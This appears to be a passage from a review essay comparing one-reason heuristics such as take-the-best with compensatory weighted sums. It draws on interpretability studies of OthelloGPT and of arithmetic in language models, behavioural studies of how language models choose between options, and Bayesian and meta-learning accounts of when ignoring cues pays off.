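A second case is OthelloGPT, a small network trained on random games of Othello to predict legal moves. A move is legal if it places a piece on an empty square next to a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces that ends with one of the player's own. A short program could apply this rule to every square.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that the network has many separate detectors for particular places on the board. In Othello, 1,036 arrangements of pieces can make a move legal. They identified 610 neurons that each detect, almost perfectly, one or more of these arrangements for a single square. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affected the other moves.

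Other rules estimate the owner of each piece, and they can be wrong. One applies when the opponent has just played on square A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied. It pushes the network towards treating those two squares and the one after them as the opponent's, even when one of the two occupied squares belongs to the player. Later layers then correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues describe the rules as adding up until the evidence for or against a legal move prevails, which is a compensatory process.

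In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used short decision trees based on the state of the board to describe individual neurons. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well and outperformed weighted sums of a few board facts. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next belongs to the opponent and the one after that belongs to the player. All three conditions must hold, so meeting two cannot make up for missing the third. Such a rule is noncompensatory, but it can still contribute to a network that is compensatory overall.

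These rules explain only some of the network's behaviour. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one arrangement that makes a move legal. On squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different arrangement made the move legal. In most cases, other mechanisms kept the move plausible.

### A collection of rules or an algorithm

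Many narrow rules may still add up to a general algorithm. A reader commenting on the OthelloGPT study pointed out that an electronic circuit for addition also consists of many simple local operations. The procedure is hard to see when they all run in parallel. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. If so, the network may contain an algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer such a description for numbers below 100. They studied Llama3.1-8B and two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had used, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In their account, the models represent each number by its position on a straight line and on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 67 to 91, a model starts with each dial at its position for 91 and turns it 67 steps further. The dial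 with ten positions starts at 1 and ends at 8, the last digit of 158.

A simple way to read off the answer is to give every candidate n the score

cos(2π(n − 158)/2) + cos(2π(n − 158)/5) + cos(2π(n − 158)/10) + cos(2π(n − 158)/100)

The number 158 scores 4, because each term reaches its maximum of 1. The number 159 scores only about 1.1. The number 168 scores about 3.8, because it has the same position as 158 on three dials and a slightly different one on the fourth. The number 258 also scores 4, so the position on the straight line has to rule it out. Each dial gives high scores to many wrong answers, but the same procedure works for any two numbers. A neuron that responds to the dial with five positions could look like a separate rule for numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

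Kantamneni and Tegmark supported this account by replacing GPT-J's representation of a number with one calculated from the dials and the line. The replacement preserved most of the original's effect on the right answer, while a version that used powers of the number instead of dials preserved less than half. They also approximated the inputs of 4,587 important neurons with formulas based on the same four periods. The model then performed about 75% as well as with the actual inputs. This is the kind of short description requested in the comment, though it is incomplete.

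They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' dials into the dials of the sum. The explanation also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well, and they accept that the dials may be one method among several. Nikankin and colleagues also think periodic features are one part of a mix that includes ranges and digit patterns.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules in Pythia-6.9B gradually approached their final form between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps, and that removing them severely reduced accuracy at every checkpoint examined. If the rules were a temporary stage on the way to a general algorithm, they should matter less as training continues. The finding is evidence against the model switching to an unrelated method late in training, but the dials could have developed over the same period, and they could be another description of some of the same neurons.

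Studies of other networks report both kinds of mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has features resembling entries in an addition table. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) reports that the chess network Leela represents good future moves internally, and that its choice of move in some positions depends on these representations. Looking ahead is a step in many search algorithms, so a network does not have to rely only on rules about the current board.

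### Rules chosen by people, in older models

Nikankin and colleagues chose their rule types by looking at what activated the neurons, and they acknowledge that these categories may reflect human ways of describing numbers. They also counted a neuron as matching a rule when as few as 60% of its most important prompts fit. The 91% figure therefore measures how often a human description fits reasonably well, and cannot show that the network divides the task into the same rules.

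The models in the original study date from 2021 to 2024, and two of them were poor at arithmetic. On additions with numbers up to 300, GPT-J was right 23% of the time and Pythia-6.9B 30%. Analysing only the problems a model solved made its mechanism easier to find, but gave a less complete picture of models that usually failed.

Current models can do much harder mathematics than any of these studies covered. The experiments on arithmetic and quantities examined short answers, but newer models can write out intermediate steps or run a program. The whole calculation can then follow a general algorithm, even if the network produces each step by adding up narrow rules.

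## How language models choose between two options described by cues

In the arithmetic experiments, researchers examined the inner workings of networks. Psychologists can usually observe only a person's choices, response times and confidence, and researchers now test language models in a similar way. Some of these tests closely resemble the city-size task.

### Comparing rivers, cities and peppers

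In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models, with about 1 to 32 billion weights each, questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The questions covered ten attributes, including city population, building height, pepper hotness and celebrities' follower counts. Each model compared every pair 12 times, using six wordings, each with the names in both orders. In separate prompts, the models estimated the figures themselves, such as the length of each river.

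The models often made choices that contradicted the numbers they gave for the two options. They would have been right considerably more often if they had chosen by comparing those numbers. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but chose less accurately.

Lehmann and colleagues suspected that three surface cues were influencing the choices: popularity (measured by page views), the order in which the question mentioned the names, and word association. Word association means how much more closely a name is associated with words such as "longest" than with words such as "shortest".

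In ordinary data, such cues often agree with the facts. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, so a model that picks it might be relying on fame or on knowledge. Lehmann and colleagues therefore recorded, for each comparison, whether each surface cue and the model's own numbers pointed to the right answer. This gave 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and they kept the same number of comparisons for each. In this balanced set, popularity points to the right answer half the time, whatever the other cues indicate.

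The study measured a cue's influence by its risk ratio, which is the model's accuracy when the cue points to the right answer divided by its accuracy when the cue points to the wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, the cue's risk ratio is 1.5. A cue with no influence has a risk ratio of 1.

Order of mention was the strongest surface cue in every model, with a risk ratio of almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and typically 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio for the models' own numbers grew with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest model.

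Every question mentions one name first, so order always discriminates between the options. If a model used take-the-best with order as its top cue, the other cues would have no effect, but all of them shifted the answers at least a little. However, these shifts are averages over ten attributes and several wordings, so a model might still rely on one cue for rivers and another for celebrities.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried to predict each choice from the surface cues alone, using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of cues into a probability. For the smallest models, these predictions were more accurate than those based on the models' own numbers. They were less accurate for larger models, but still competitive.

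Most choices agreed with at least one of the two predictions, but this would often happen by chance. With only two options, any choice must agree with one prediction whenever the predictions differ, so if they differed on half of the questions, a coin toss would agree with at least one of them 75% of the time. On the more informative questions, where the predictions differed, the 1-billion-weight models' choices more often matched the surface cues, and the largest models' choices more often matched their own numbers.

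### Popularity and the recognition heuristic

A preference for popular names resembles the recognition heuristic, which was the first step of take-the-best in the city-size simulation. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), a median of 93% of people's judgements about city size agreed with this heuristic when they recognised only one of the two cities.

The resemblance is loose, because the recognition heuristic applies only when a person has heard of one option and not the other. Lehmann and colleagues selected the most popular entities in each category, so the models' training data probably included most of the names, though some were more popular than others.

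Popularity also had a much weaker influence than a strict rule would produce. A model that always picked the more popular name would be right in every balanced comparison where popularity helps and wrong in every one where it misleads. Suppose instead that a model is right 60% of the time overall and has a risk ratio of 1.25 for popularity. It is then right about 67% of the time when popularity helps and 53% when it misleads, so it picks the more popular name in only 57% of comparisons.

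The 93% figure for people is not directly comparable, because people often have other knowledge that also favours the recognised city. Psychologists have long argued about how to separate the effect of recognition from the effect of this other knowledge. Oppenheimer found that people often judged invented cities to be larger than real ones they knew to be small, so they did not always choose the city they recognised. Yet a reanalysis of other experiments found that about half of the participants chose the recognised option on every trial, even when as many as three cues counted against it.

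People also rely on recognition more where it works. In Rüdiger Pohl's study of Swiss cities, 89% of judgements about population agreed with the recognition heuristic, compared with 54% of judgements about distance from the centre of Switzerland. Recognition had a validity of .86 for population and only .51 for distance. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* also reports that people with higher cognitive ability use recognition more when it succeeds and less when it doesn't.

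### Choosing a tool or adding up cues

Larger language models are similarly selective. Lehmann and colleagues compared cases in which a model followed its numbers against the surface cues with cases in which it followed the cues against its numbers. In the 32-billion-weight models, the gap between the two numbers was on average about 0.8 standard deviations larger when the model followed its numbers. In the 1-billion-weight models, the difference was only about 0.04. The larger models also followed their numbers more often when those numbers were accurate and varied little between wordings.

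Lehmann and colleagues conclude that models switch between two strategies, and that larger models switch more sensibly. This fits the idea of an adaptive toolbox, in which a person picks the heuristic that suits the task.

A single weighted sum could produce the same pattern. Suppose popularity always counts for 1 point, while a model's numbers count for 3 points when two rivers differ greatly in length and 0.5 when their lengths are close. The numbers then determine the choice in the first case and popularity does in the second, although the model combines its cues the same way both times. Psychologists who favour a single mechanism make the same argument about people. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) supports this possibility. Its model, which learned from many tasks generated by a language model, predicted people's individual choices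 better than established psychological models did, without a separate hand-designed heuristic for each task.

A researcher could distinguish between the two accounts by keeping the gap between the numbers fixed and adding surface cues that favor the other option. If the model has switched to using only the numbers, the extra cues should make no difference. If it adds up the numbers and the cues, enough extra cues should reverse its choice.

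With step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of the three Qwen3 models rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and so did the agreement between their choices and their own numbers. Agreement was still well below 100%. In many of the reasoning texts that Lehmann and colleagues inspected, the model seemed to settle on an answer before recalling any figures and then used the figures to justify it. The improvement therefore does not show that the models learned to retrieve two numbers and compare them.

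### Options with four graded attributes

A choice between rivers depends on facts that a model may or may not have learned. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, instead showed models all the information, as many psychologists do with people. They invented pairs of drugs, public policies and software systems, and rated each option low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

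Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in one setting with more reasoning and one with little or none. For each of these eight settings and each theme, they fitted a weighted sum to the choices on 400 pairs:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, from −2 to 2. Each β is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ measures any general preference for the option labelled A. Freedman and Toni then used the formula to predict choices on 100 new pairs and compared it with two rules that need no fitting. One gives every attribute the same weight, and the other, tallying, also ignores the size of the differences.

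| Rule | Drugs | Policies | Software | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weighted sum | 77.9% | 83.2% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Equal weights | 70.3% | 68.6% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| Tallying | 62.4% | 63.8% | 63.9% | 63.4% |

Tallying and equal weighting lose accuracy partly because they often tie, and Freedman and Toni scored each tie as a prediction of A. If the three levels are equally likely, tallying ties on 36% of pairs and equal weighting on 25%. Predicting A on a tie should be right about half the time, since each option appears equally often as A and as B. On the remaining pairs, tallying would then match about 71% of choices and equal weighting about 76%.

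Neither the main comparison nor the appendix includes take-the-best or any other one-reason rule. This is a serious gap because, with the fitted weights, a one-reason rule would often agree with a weighted sum. For Qwen3-14B without reasoning, effectiveness had 40% of the total weight in the policy theme, compliance and safety had 22% each, and ease of implementation had 16%. These weights are compensatory, because a policy that is one level better on effectiveness loses by 40 to 60 to one that is one level better on the other three attributes. But take-the-best, using the same order of attributes, would still agree with this weighted sum on about 81% of the possible pairs.

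The weighted sum matched 88.7% of this model's choices. Take-the-best could have matched anywhere from about 70% to 92%, depending on which pairs the weighted sum got wrong. There is some reason to expect a lower figure, because compliance and safety had almost the same weight. A model that followed a strict order would tend to produce weights that fall steeply from one attribute to the next.

An alternative model in the appendix also provides indirect evidence. It estimates a separate probability for each combination of the four differences, so in principle it can represent any rule, including take-the-best. It matched 80.6% of choices, hardly more than the weighted sum did. But there were only 400 pairs for the 464 combinations the design allows, and where data were scarce the model relied on a formula much like the weighted sum.

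### Removing one cue at a time

Freedman and Toni also ran experiments that come closer to a direct test. They set one attribute to "medium" for both options, left the others unchanged and checked whether the model's choice flipped. Under a one-reason rule, neutralising a lower-ranked attribute should never flip a choice that a higher-ranked one settles. Neutralising the lowest-ranked of the four attributes should have no effect, because it could decide only between options that tied on the other three. The design excludes such pairs, since one option would be at least as good as the other on every attribute.

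The table shows how often neutralising each attribute should flip the choice if a model uses take-the-best and all levels are equally likely. Freedman and Toni report each attribute's share of the total effect. The figures for the two language models are estimates based on these shares, assuming that the shares refer to flipped choices.

| Flips after neutralising the attribute ranked | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
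|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 52% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Take-the-best with 17% random flips | 51% | 28% | 20% | 17% |
| Qwen3-14B, policies | 46% | 20% | 21% | 17% |
| Ministral-3-14B, software | 38% | 31% | 19% | 14% |

The last column does not rule out take-the-best, though it appears to. Language models choose partly at random when they generate text, so some choices would flip even if nothing changed. When Freedman and Toni varied the order of the options or attributes and sampled repeatedly, two answers to the same problem differed about 27% of the time across all the models. If 17% of choices flipped at random, take-the-best would produce a pattern fairly close to that of Qwen3-14B.

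A further experiment gives clearer evidence. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B chose between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, each described by six attributes. If a model used take-the-best, neutralising its top attribute should flip about 40% of its choices under the same assumptions, and randomness could only move this figure towards 50%. Neutralising any one attribute flipped at most 24% of choices for GPT-5-mini and 23% for Qwen3-14B, too few for a model that always checks attributes in a fixed order and decides on the first one that differs.

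The models' own explanations are a poor guide to how they decide. The prompt required them to name the single most important attribute, so naming one is not evidence that they used only one. The attribute they named was the one that contributed most to the fitted sum in only 61% of cases. In the other cases, neutralising the largest contributor flipped 60% of choices, while neutralising the named attribute flipped 31%.

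### Price against quality and return against risk

Economists have studied similar trade-offs with larger sets of options. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as a jar of jam or a chef's knife. The premium version was always better and more expensive.

Both price and quality affected the choice in the ten models for which Sun and colleagues could measure these effects. Doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, while doubling the corresponding ratio of quality scores raised it by 44 points.

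Sun and colleagues also varied the shopping situation, for instance by presenting the purchase as a small treat or a routine one. When people buy a treat, they give more weight to quality and less to price. Like people, the models favored the premium product more when the situation suggested pleasure, choosing it on average more than twice as often as when the situation suggested practicality. But the weights did not consistently change as they do in people. Only 26% of the combinations of model and situation showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both.

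The effect was also strongest when a model had little preference between the two versions under a neutral description. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in the models' internal scores as well as their choices, so the situation did more than add a fixed amount to the premium product's score. Neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied choices between investments. They gave 12 models the expected return μ and the standard deviation σ of each option, both in percent, and fitted the formula

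value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A larger β means stronger risk aversion. Suppose one investment has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 12% and 35%. With a β of 0.003, close to the estimate for Qwen3-8B, their values are about 7.1 and 7.9, which favors the riskier investment. With a β of 0.011, close to the estimate for Ministral 3, the values are about 4.8 and −3.1, which favors the safer one.

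For seven of the models, Buchanan and Foster could read the internal scores the network gives each answer. These scores measure how strongly it prefers one option, even when its choice stays the same. After correction for option order, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in these preferences. If a model considered only the return, knowing the risk would not improve the prediction. The pattern they measured is a trade-off between two cues, although they compare such one-word answers to "fast and associative heuristics".

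Most models also strongly favoured one label when two investments were identical except for their labels, and GPT-4o gave it almost all of the probability. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than both changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Gemma 4's average score on this test corresponds to a change in those odds by a factor of about 15. Neither effect follows from take-the-best, tallying or a weighted sum with fixed weights, because all three compare two options using only the cues of those options.

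Trade-offs like these may not amount to a utility function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the numerical judgements they tested.

### Abrupt thresholds

Some choices look less like a gradual trade-off. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to accept or refuse offers on a user's behalf, such as €10 for waiting another 30 minutes. The offers ranged from €0.10 to €1,000 in exchange for waiting, walking, hunger or pain.

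Most models switched abruptly from refusing to accepting as the reward increased. This is consistent with a weighted sum, whose answer also changes as soon as one total exceeds the other. In a trade-off, however, the minimum accepted reward should rise with the inconvenience, and in some cases it hardly did. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, and Llama and DeepSeek-V3 accepted a similar sum for any electric shock below about 67% of the user's pain tolerance. This looks more like a set of minimum standards than a trade-off in which each extra hour or unit of pain requires more money.

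Mixtral refused every offer involving pain, even €1,000 for a shock at 10% of the user's tolerance. Its choices about pain were noncompensatory, meaning that no amount of money within the range tested outweighed the pain. But it accepted almost any reward for waiting another hour for food, so a model can be noncompensatory about one cue and not about another.

Other responses don't fit any of the rules. Most of the models turned down some offers of money for no inconvenience, and some refused rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting slightly different sums. Wording also had large effects. Llama required about €0.96 to wait an hour whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser, but refused even €1,000 when the prompt was in Chinese. Step-by-step reasoning removed many of the refusals of free money and made the thresholds less abrupt, but made the answers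 more erratic.

### What a good fit leaves open

A weighted sum can predict choices well even if the model decides in another way. Suppose a model chose the cheaper product when the prices differed by more than 20% and the better product otherwise. On average, its choices would respond to both price and quality, as those in the jam experiment did. Yet no advantage in quality could make up for a price difference above 20%. Testing for such a rule requires pairs in which one product is much cheaper and the other has an even larger advantage in quality.

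A model might also base each choice on a single attribute that varies from trial to trial. If it picked the attribute at random, with a probability equal to that attribute's weight, its choices would resemble a weighted sum when averaged over many trials, but individual choices would be hard to predict. With Qwen3-14B's weights in the policy theme, the best possible prediction would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the fitted sum. This kind of random selection is therefore unlikely, although a model that varied its order of attributes more systematically could be more predictable.

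*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tested language models as substitutes for people in surveys that ask respondents to choose between profiles with several attributes. The models roughly matched how often people favoured each attribute, but they did not consistently match the combinations people chose. For example, a model can match the average preference for skilled workers but misjudge how people weigh skill against country of origin.

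Sun and colleagues point out that similar behaviour does not establish a similar mechanism, and that showing a similar mechanism would probably require experiments on a model's internal representations. Behavioural studies could still narrow the possibilities by comparing take-the-best, tallying and the weighted sum, as Jagadish and colleagues did for people. None of these five studies of language models compared all three.

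These results also cover a narrow range of cases. Each option had two to six displayed attributes, or only a name in the comparisons of rivers and cities, whereas a language model often has thousands of words to draw on. Many of the models were small, and even the newest, such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are no longer the most capable. Larger models were more selective in the comparisons of rivers and cities but not reliably less sensitive to framing, so the results are an uncertain guide to how current models choose.

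## When ignoring cues pays, and when a network learns to do it

In the experiments on language models' choices, most models gave weight to several cues. Training favours ignoring useful cues if this improves the network's answers on new cases, or if the training penalises complexity as well as errors. Whether either happens depends on the amount of data and the kind of penalty.

### Noisy weights

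Psychologists call it a less-is-more effect when a rule predicts better by using less information, as take-the-best did in the 1999 contest. The usual explanation divides a method's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the method cannot represent the true relationship. Variance is the error that comes from chance patterns in the training sample.

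Suppose the best weights for two cues are 0.6 and 0.4. Regression estimates these weights correctly on average, but after ten training cases each estimate is typically off by 0.3. If the two errors are independent, regression ranks the cues in the wrong order in about a third of samples. Setting both weights to 0.5 makes each one off by exactly 0.1. The average squared error per weight is therefore 0.3² = 0.09 for regression and 0.1² = 0.01 for equal weights. Regression's average squared error is inversely proportional to the number of cases, so it matches that of equal weights at 90 cases and is lower after that.

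A third method starts at 0.5 and moves part of the way towards the regression estimate. Moving 10% of the way is best after 10 cases, 50% after 90 and 91% after 900.

| Average squared error per weight | 10 cases | 90 cases | 900 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Equal weights | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| Best blend of the two | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0009 |

The same mechanism can explain why take-the-best lost its lead on house prices when Parpart and colleagues raised the number of training cases from 20 to 100. Each case is a pair of houses from a set of 22, described by ten cues. Regression fits one weight per cue, so it had two cases per weight with the smaller training set and ten with the larger. It also has to account for overlap between cues, and there are 45 pairs of cues. Take-the-best ignores overlap and needs only the order of the validities, so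 a small error in a validity matters only if it changes the order.

*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) reviews other work on when heuristics succeed. Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia found that take-the-best and equal weighting both do well when there are few observations relative to the number of cues. Take-the-best tends to do well when cue validities differ widely, and equal weighting when they are similar.

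### From regression to tallying

Parpart and colleagues place heuristics and regression on a single scale, which measures the strength of a learner's prior. A prior is what a Bayesian learner assumes about the weights before seeing any data. Ordinary regression corresponds to a prior with no strength at all, and heuristics to infinitely strong ones. For tallying, the derivation has four steps:

1. Code each pair of options as a row of cue differences (1, −1 or 0), as in the city-size network, and code the outcome y as 1 or −1 in the same way.
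2. Choose the weights w that minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖², where X contains the coded rows. The first term adds up the squared prediction errors, and the second is θ times the sum of the squared weights. This method is ridge regression. With θ = 0 it is ordinary regression, and as θ grows the weights shrink towards zero.
3. Interpret the penalty as a prior. Ridge regression gives the same weights as a Bayesian learner who assumes that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation η. The two are related by θ = σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. A smaller η means a stronger prior.
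4. Assume that the learner already knows the direction of each cue, and cut off the half of each bell curve that has the wrong sign.

The fourth step turns ridge regression into what Parpart and colleagues call the half-ridge model. With every cue coded so that its weight is positive, the prior and its limit are

w ~ N(0, η²I), restricted to wᵢ ≥ 0

E[wᵢ/η] → √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 as η → 0

As the weights shrink towards zero, they all approach the same multiple of η, so the ratio between any two approaches 1. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes a choice, so in the limit the learner tallies.

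Suppose one cue has been right 20 more times than wrong, and another 5 more times. The cues do not overlap, and σ is 1. With η = 0.01, ridge regression gives them weights of about 0.002 and 0.0005, a ratio of 4 to 1. But the uncertainty about each weight is about 0.01, much larger than the weights. Cutting off the negative part of each weight's distribution raises the average weights to about 0.0088 and 0.0082, a ratio of only 1.07, so the training data now have almost no effect on the cues' relative weights.

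Parpart and colleagues ran the half-ridge model on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, using 21 prior strengths and up to 115 training pairs. A prior of intermediate strength was most accurate on every data set and at every training size, so it always beat tallying.

Regression also beat tallying in this test. The cue directions were fixed in advance, so regression could not give any cue the wrong sign. Some of tallying's success in other comparisons therefore depends on regression giving cues the wrong sign.

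### From regression to take-the-best

Take-the-best requires a prior against overlap between cues. For this purpose, Parpart and colleagues built a model that makes a separate prediction for each cue. Each prediction has one direct weight, for its own cue, and a cross-weight for each of the others. The prior penalises only the cross-weights.

With no penalty, every prediction matches that of ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, the cross-weights become zero and each prediction depends only on its own cue. The direct weight is then 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity, so a cue with a validity of .87 gets a weight of .74 and one with .50 gets zero.

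The model chooses the option favoured by whichever prediction is furthest from zero. Cues on which the options tie predict zero, so under an infinite penalty the model uses the most valid cue that discriminates, as take-the-best does. If the model instead counts how many predictions favour each option, the same prior produces tallying. The prior explains why these heuristics ignore overlap between cues, but take-the-best decides on one cue because of the decision rule that Parpart and colleagues attached to the prior.

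With 10 or 20 training pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 of the 20 data sets, and tallying beat it on 11. Intermediate priors again did better than either extreme. According to the article's main text, this held for all 20 data sets, but according to its appendix, the take-the-best version only "usually" performed best with an intermediate prior.

### Can discarding information be optimal?

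Parpart and colleagues conclude that discarding information is never optimal. A Bayesian learner with the right prior can give an unreliable cue a small weight, and a useless one almost none, so extra information cannot make its predictions worse on average. On this view, take-the-best beats regression because regression fits its weights too closely to the data, and a method that used every cue but fit the weights less closely would beat both.

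Gigerenzer and Brighton had argued the opposite nine years earlier in *Homo Heuristicus*. They hold that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort to use. Their argument concerns an uncertain world, in which nobody can specify the right prior and conditions may change.

The example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 illustrates both difficulties. Choosing the best blend requires knowing that the true weights lie 0.1 away from 0.5. After ten cases, a learner who moved half the way from equal weights to the regression estimate, instead of a tenth, would have an average squared error of 0.025, which is better than regression but worse than equal weights.

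Now suppose the two cues swap their true weights after the learner has estimated the weights from 90 cases. The error rises from 0.01 to 0.05 for regression and from 0.005 to 0.025 for the blend, but stays at 0.01 for equal weights.

A Bayesian can answer that the prior should have allowed for a swap. A learner who considered a swap and no swap equally likely would give both cues a weight of 0.5, however strongly the sample favoured one of them. The best Bayesian policy would then be to ignore the sample's evidence about which cue is better, and the two sides would agree. They disagree about whether a learner can know which changes to allow for.

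The simulations do not settle this. Parpart and colleagues compared all the prior strengths on the test pairs. This showed that some intermediate prior beats both extremes, but a learner with ten training pairs has to choose a prior before seeing the test. The best strength in their simulations was roughly the same for every training size, which makes the choice easier within one data set, but Parpart and colleagues accept that it may differ between domains. The training and test pairs also came from the same stable set of objects, so the simulations could not measure how well each method works when conditions change.

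### Networks with a penalty on complexity

Parpart and colleagues started from known heuristics and found priors that produce them. Binz and colleagues instead trained a neural network and examined which strategies it learned. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. The training rewarded good decisions and penalised description length, the number of bits needed to write down the decision procedure. Weights that must be specified more precisely take more bits.

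The strategy depended on what information about the cues was available in advance:

| Available in advance | Strategy the network learned |
|---|---|
| The ranking of the cues | One-reason choice, using the top cue |
| The direction of each cue | Equal weighting |
| Neither | A weighted combination of several cues |

The second row matches the half-ridge model, which also needs the cue directions to reach equal weights. Binz and colleagues then tested the predictions in three experiments with people. They report that the vast majority of participants used a heuristic when it was the best strategy for someone with limited computing resources.

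The cues in these experiments were continuous, like a film's average rating, so two options almost never tied on the top cue. The one-reason strategy therefore did not need take-the-best's search through lower-ranked cues.

In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) earlier combined the same kind of training with limits on resources for a two-armed bandit task. In this task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. Different versions of their network resembled different human participants. One training method can thus produce a range of strategies, which helps explain why people differ but makes the theory harder to refute.

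Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, extended the idea to a pair of networks of equal size that receive the same inputs. One computes a simple policy π₀, and the other computes the policy π that determines what the system does. Training maximises

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

Here E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) is the complexity of the simple policy, L(π|π₀) measures how far the acting policy departs from it, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training limits complexity by adding random noise to π₀'s weights and favouring noisier weights, which carry less information.

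They measured reliance on one cue with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For n cues with weights w₁ to wₙ, all taken as positive, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ wᵢ)

Equal weights give 0. If one of n cues has all the weight, the result is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 for four cues and approaches 1 as n grows. The weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.25.

On the task from the Binz study, the system relied mainly on one cue, as human participants had. When Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the penalty for departing from the simple policy, the system's choices became compensatory. The simple policy still followed its one-reason rule, and the system's policy diverged from it most when the system's choice went against that rule.

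Moskovitz and colleagues also report that, without the complexity penalty, the same network in the Binz study learned a more accurate compensatory strategy that weighed the cues more evenly. The task alone was not enough to produce a one-reason rule, even in an environment where such a rule worked well.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the weights are, not whether cues trade off. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 are noncompensatory and have a coefficient of 0.38. The weights 10, 9, 2 and 0 have a higher coefficient, 0.44, yet the second and third cues together can outweigh the first. A high value is good evidence that a network concentrates on few cues, but only values close to the maximum imply that the top cue always outweighs the others combined.

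A complexity penalty is one way to shape what a network learns, and the choice of training tasks is another. The network in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, which practised on tasks generated by a language model, predicted people's choices better than rivals that included a single-cue rule, an equal-weighting rule and a network trained on tasks with hand-designed statistics. The single-cue rule gives the probability of a choice as

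p = Φ(θx*/(√2σ))

where x* is the value of the most predictive cue, θ is its weight, σ is the amount of noise and Φ converts the result into a probability. If θx* equals σ, the rule predicts the favoured option 76% of the time. The equal-weighting rule replaces x* with the sum of all the cues. Each rule has just one weight to fit, so neither can shift between one-reason choice and equal weighting as the task changes. Beating them shows that people do not follow either rule throughout, but it leaves open whether the network comes close to one of them on particular tasks.

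### A cost that remains when computation is free

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, gives a reason to ignore cues that would apply even to an agent with unlimited computing power. The theory belongs to active inference, an approach from neuroscience in which an agent acts so as to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Bogdan's agent is unsure how reliable its own evidence is. The benefit of using the kth cue is

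ΔG(k) = I(k) − C(k)

I(k) is the information the cue is expected to give about the right answer. C(k) is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about its own reliability, which the theory counts against using the cue. Later cues tend to add less information, so an agent that is unsure enough of its reliability reaches a point after which more cues do harm. In a simulation with 30 cues, the best stopping point fell from the 30th cue to the 5th as this uncertainty grew.

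Another theorem states when the agent chooses exactly as take-the-best does. Each cue has a strength L = ln(v/(1 − v)), where v is its validity, and the strengths must meet Martignon and Hoffrage's condition for noncompensatory weights. Validities of .90, .70, .65 and .55 give strengths of 2.20, 0.85, 0.62 and 0.20, which meet the condition. If the first validity is .80 instead, its strength is 1.39, less than the other three combined (1.67), and the agent's choices can differ from those of take-the-best.

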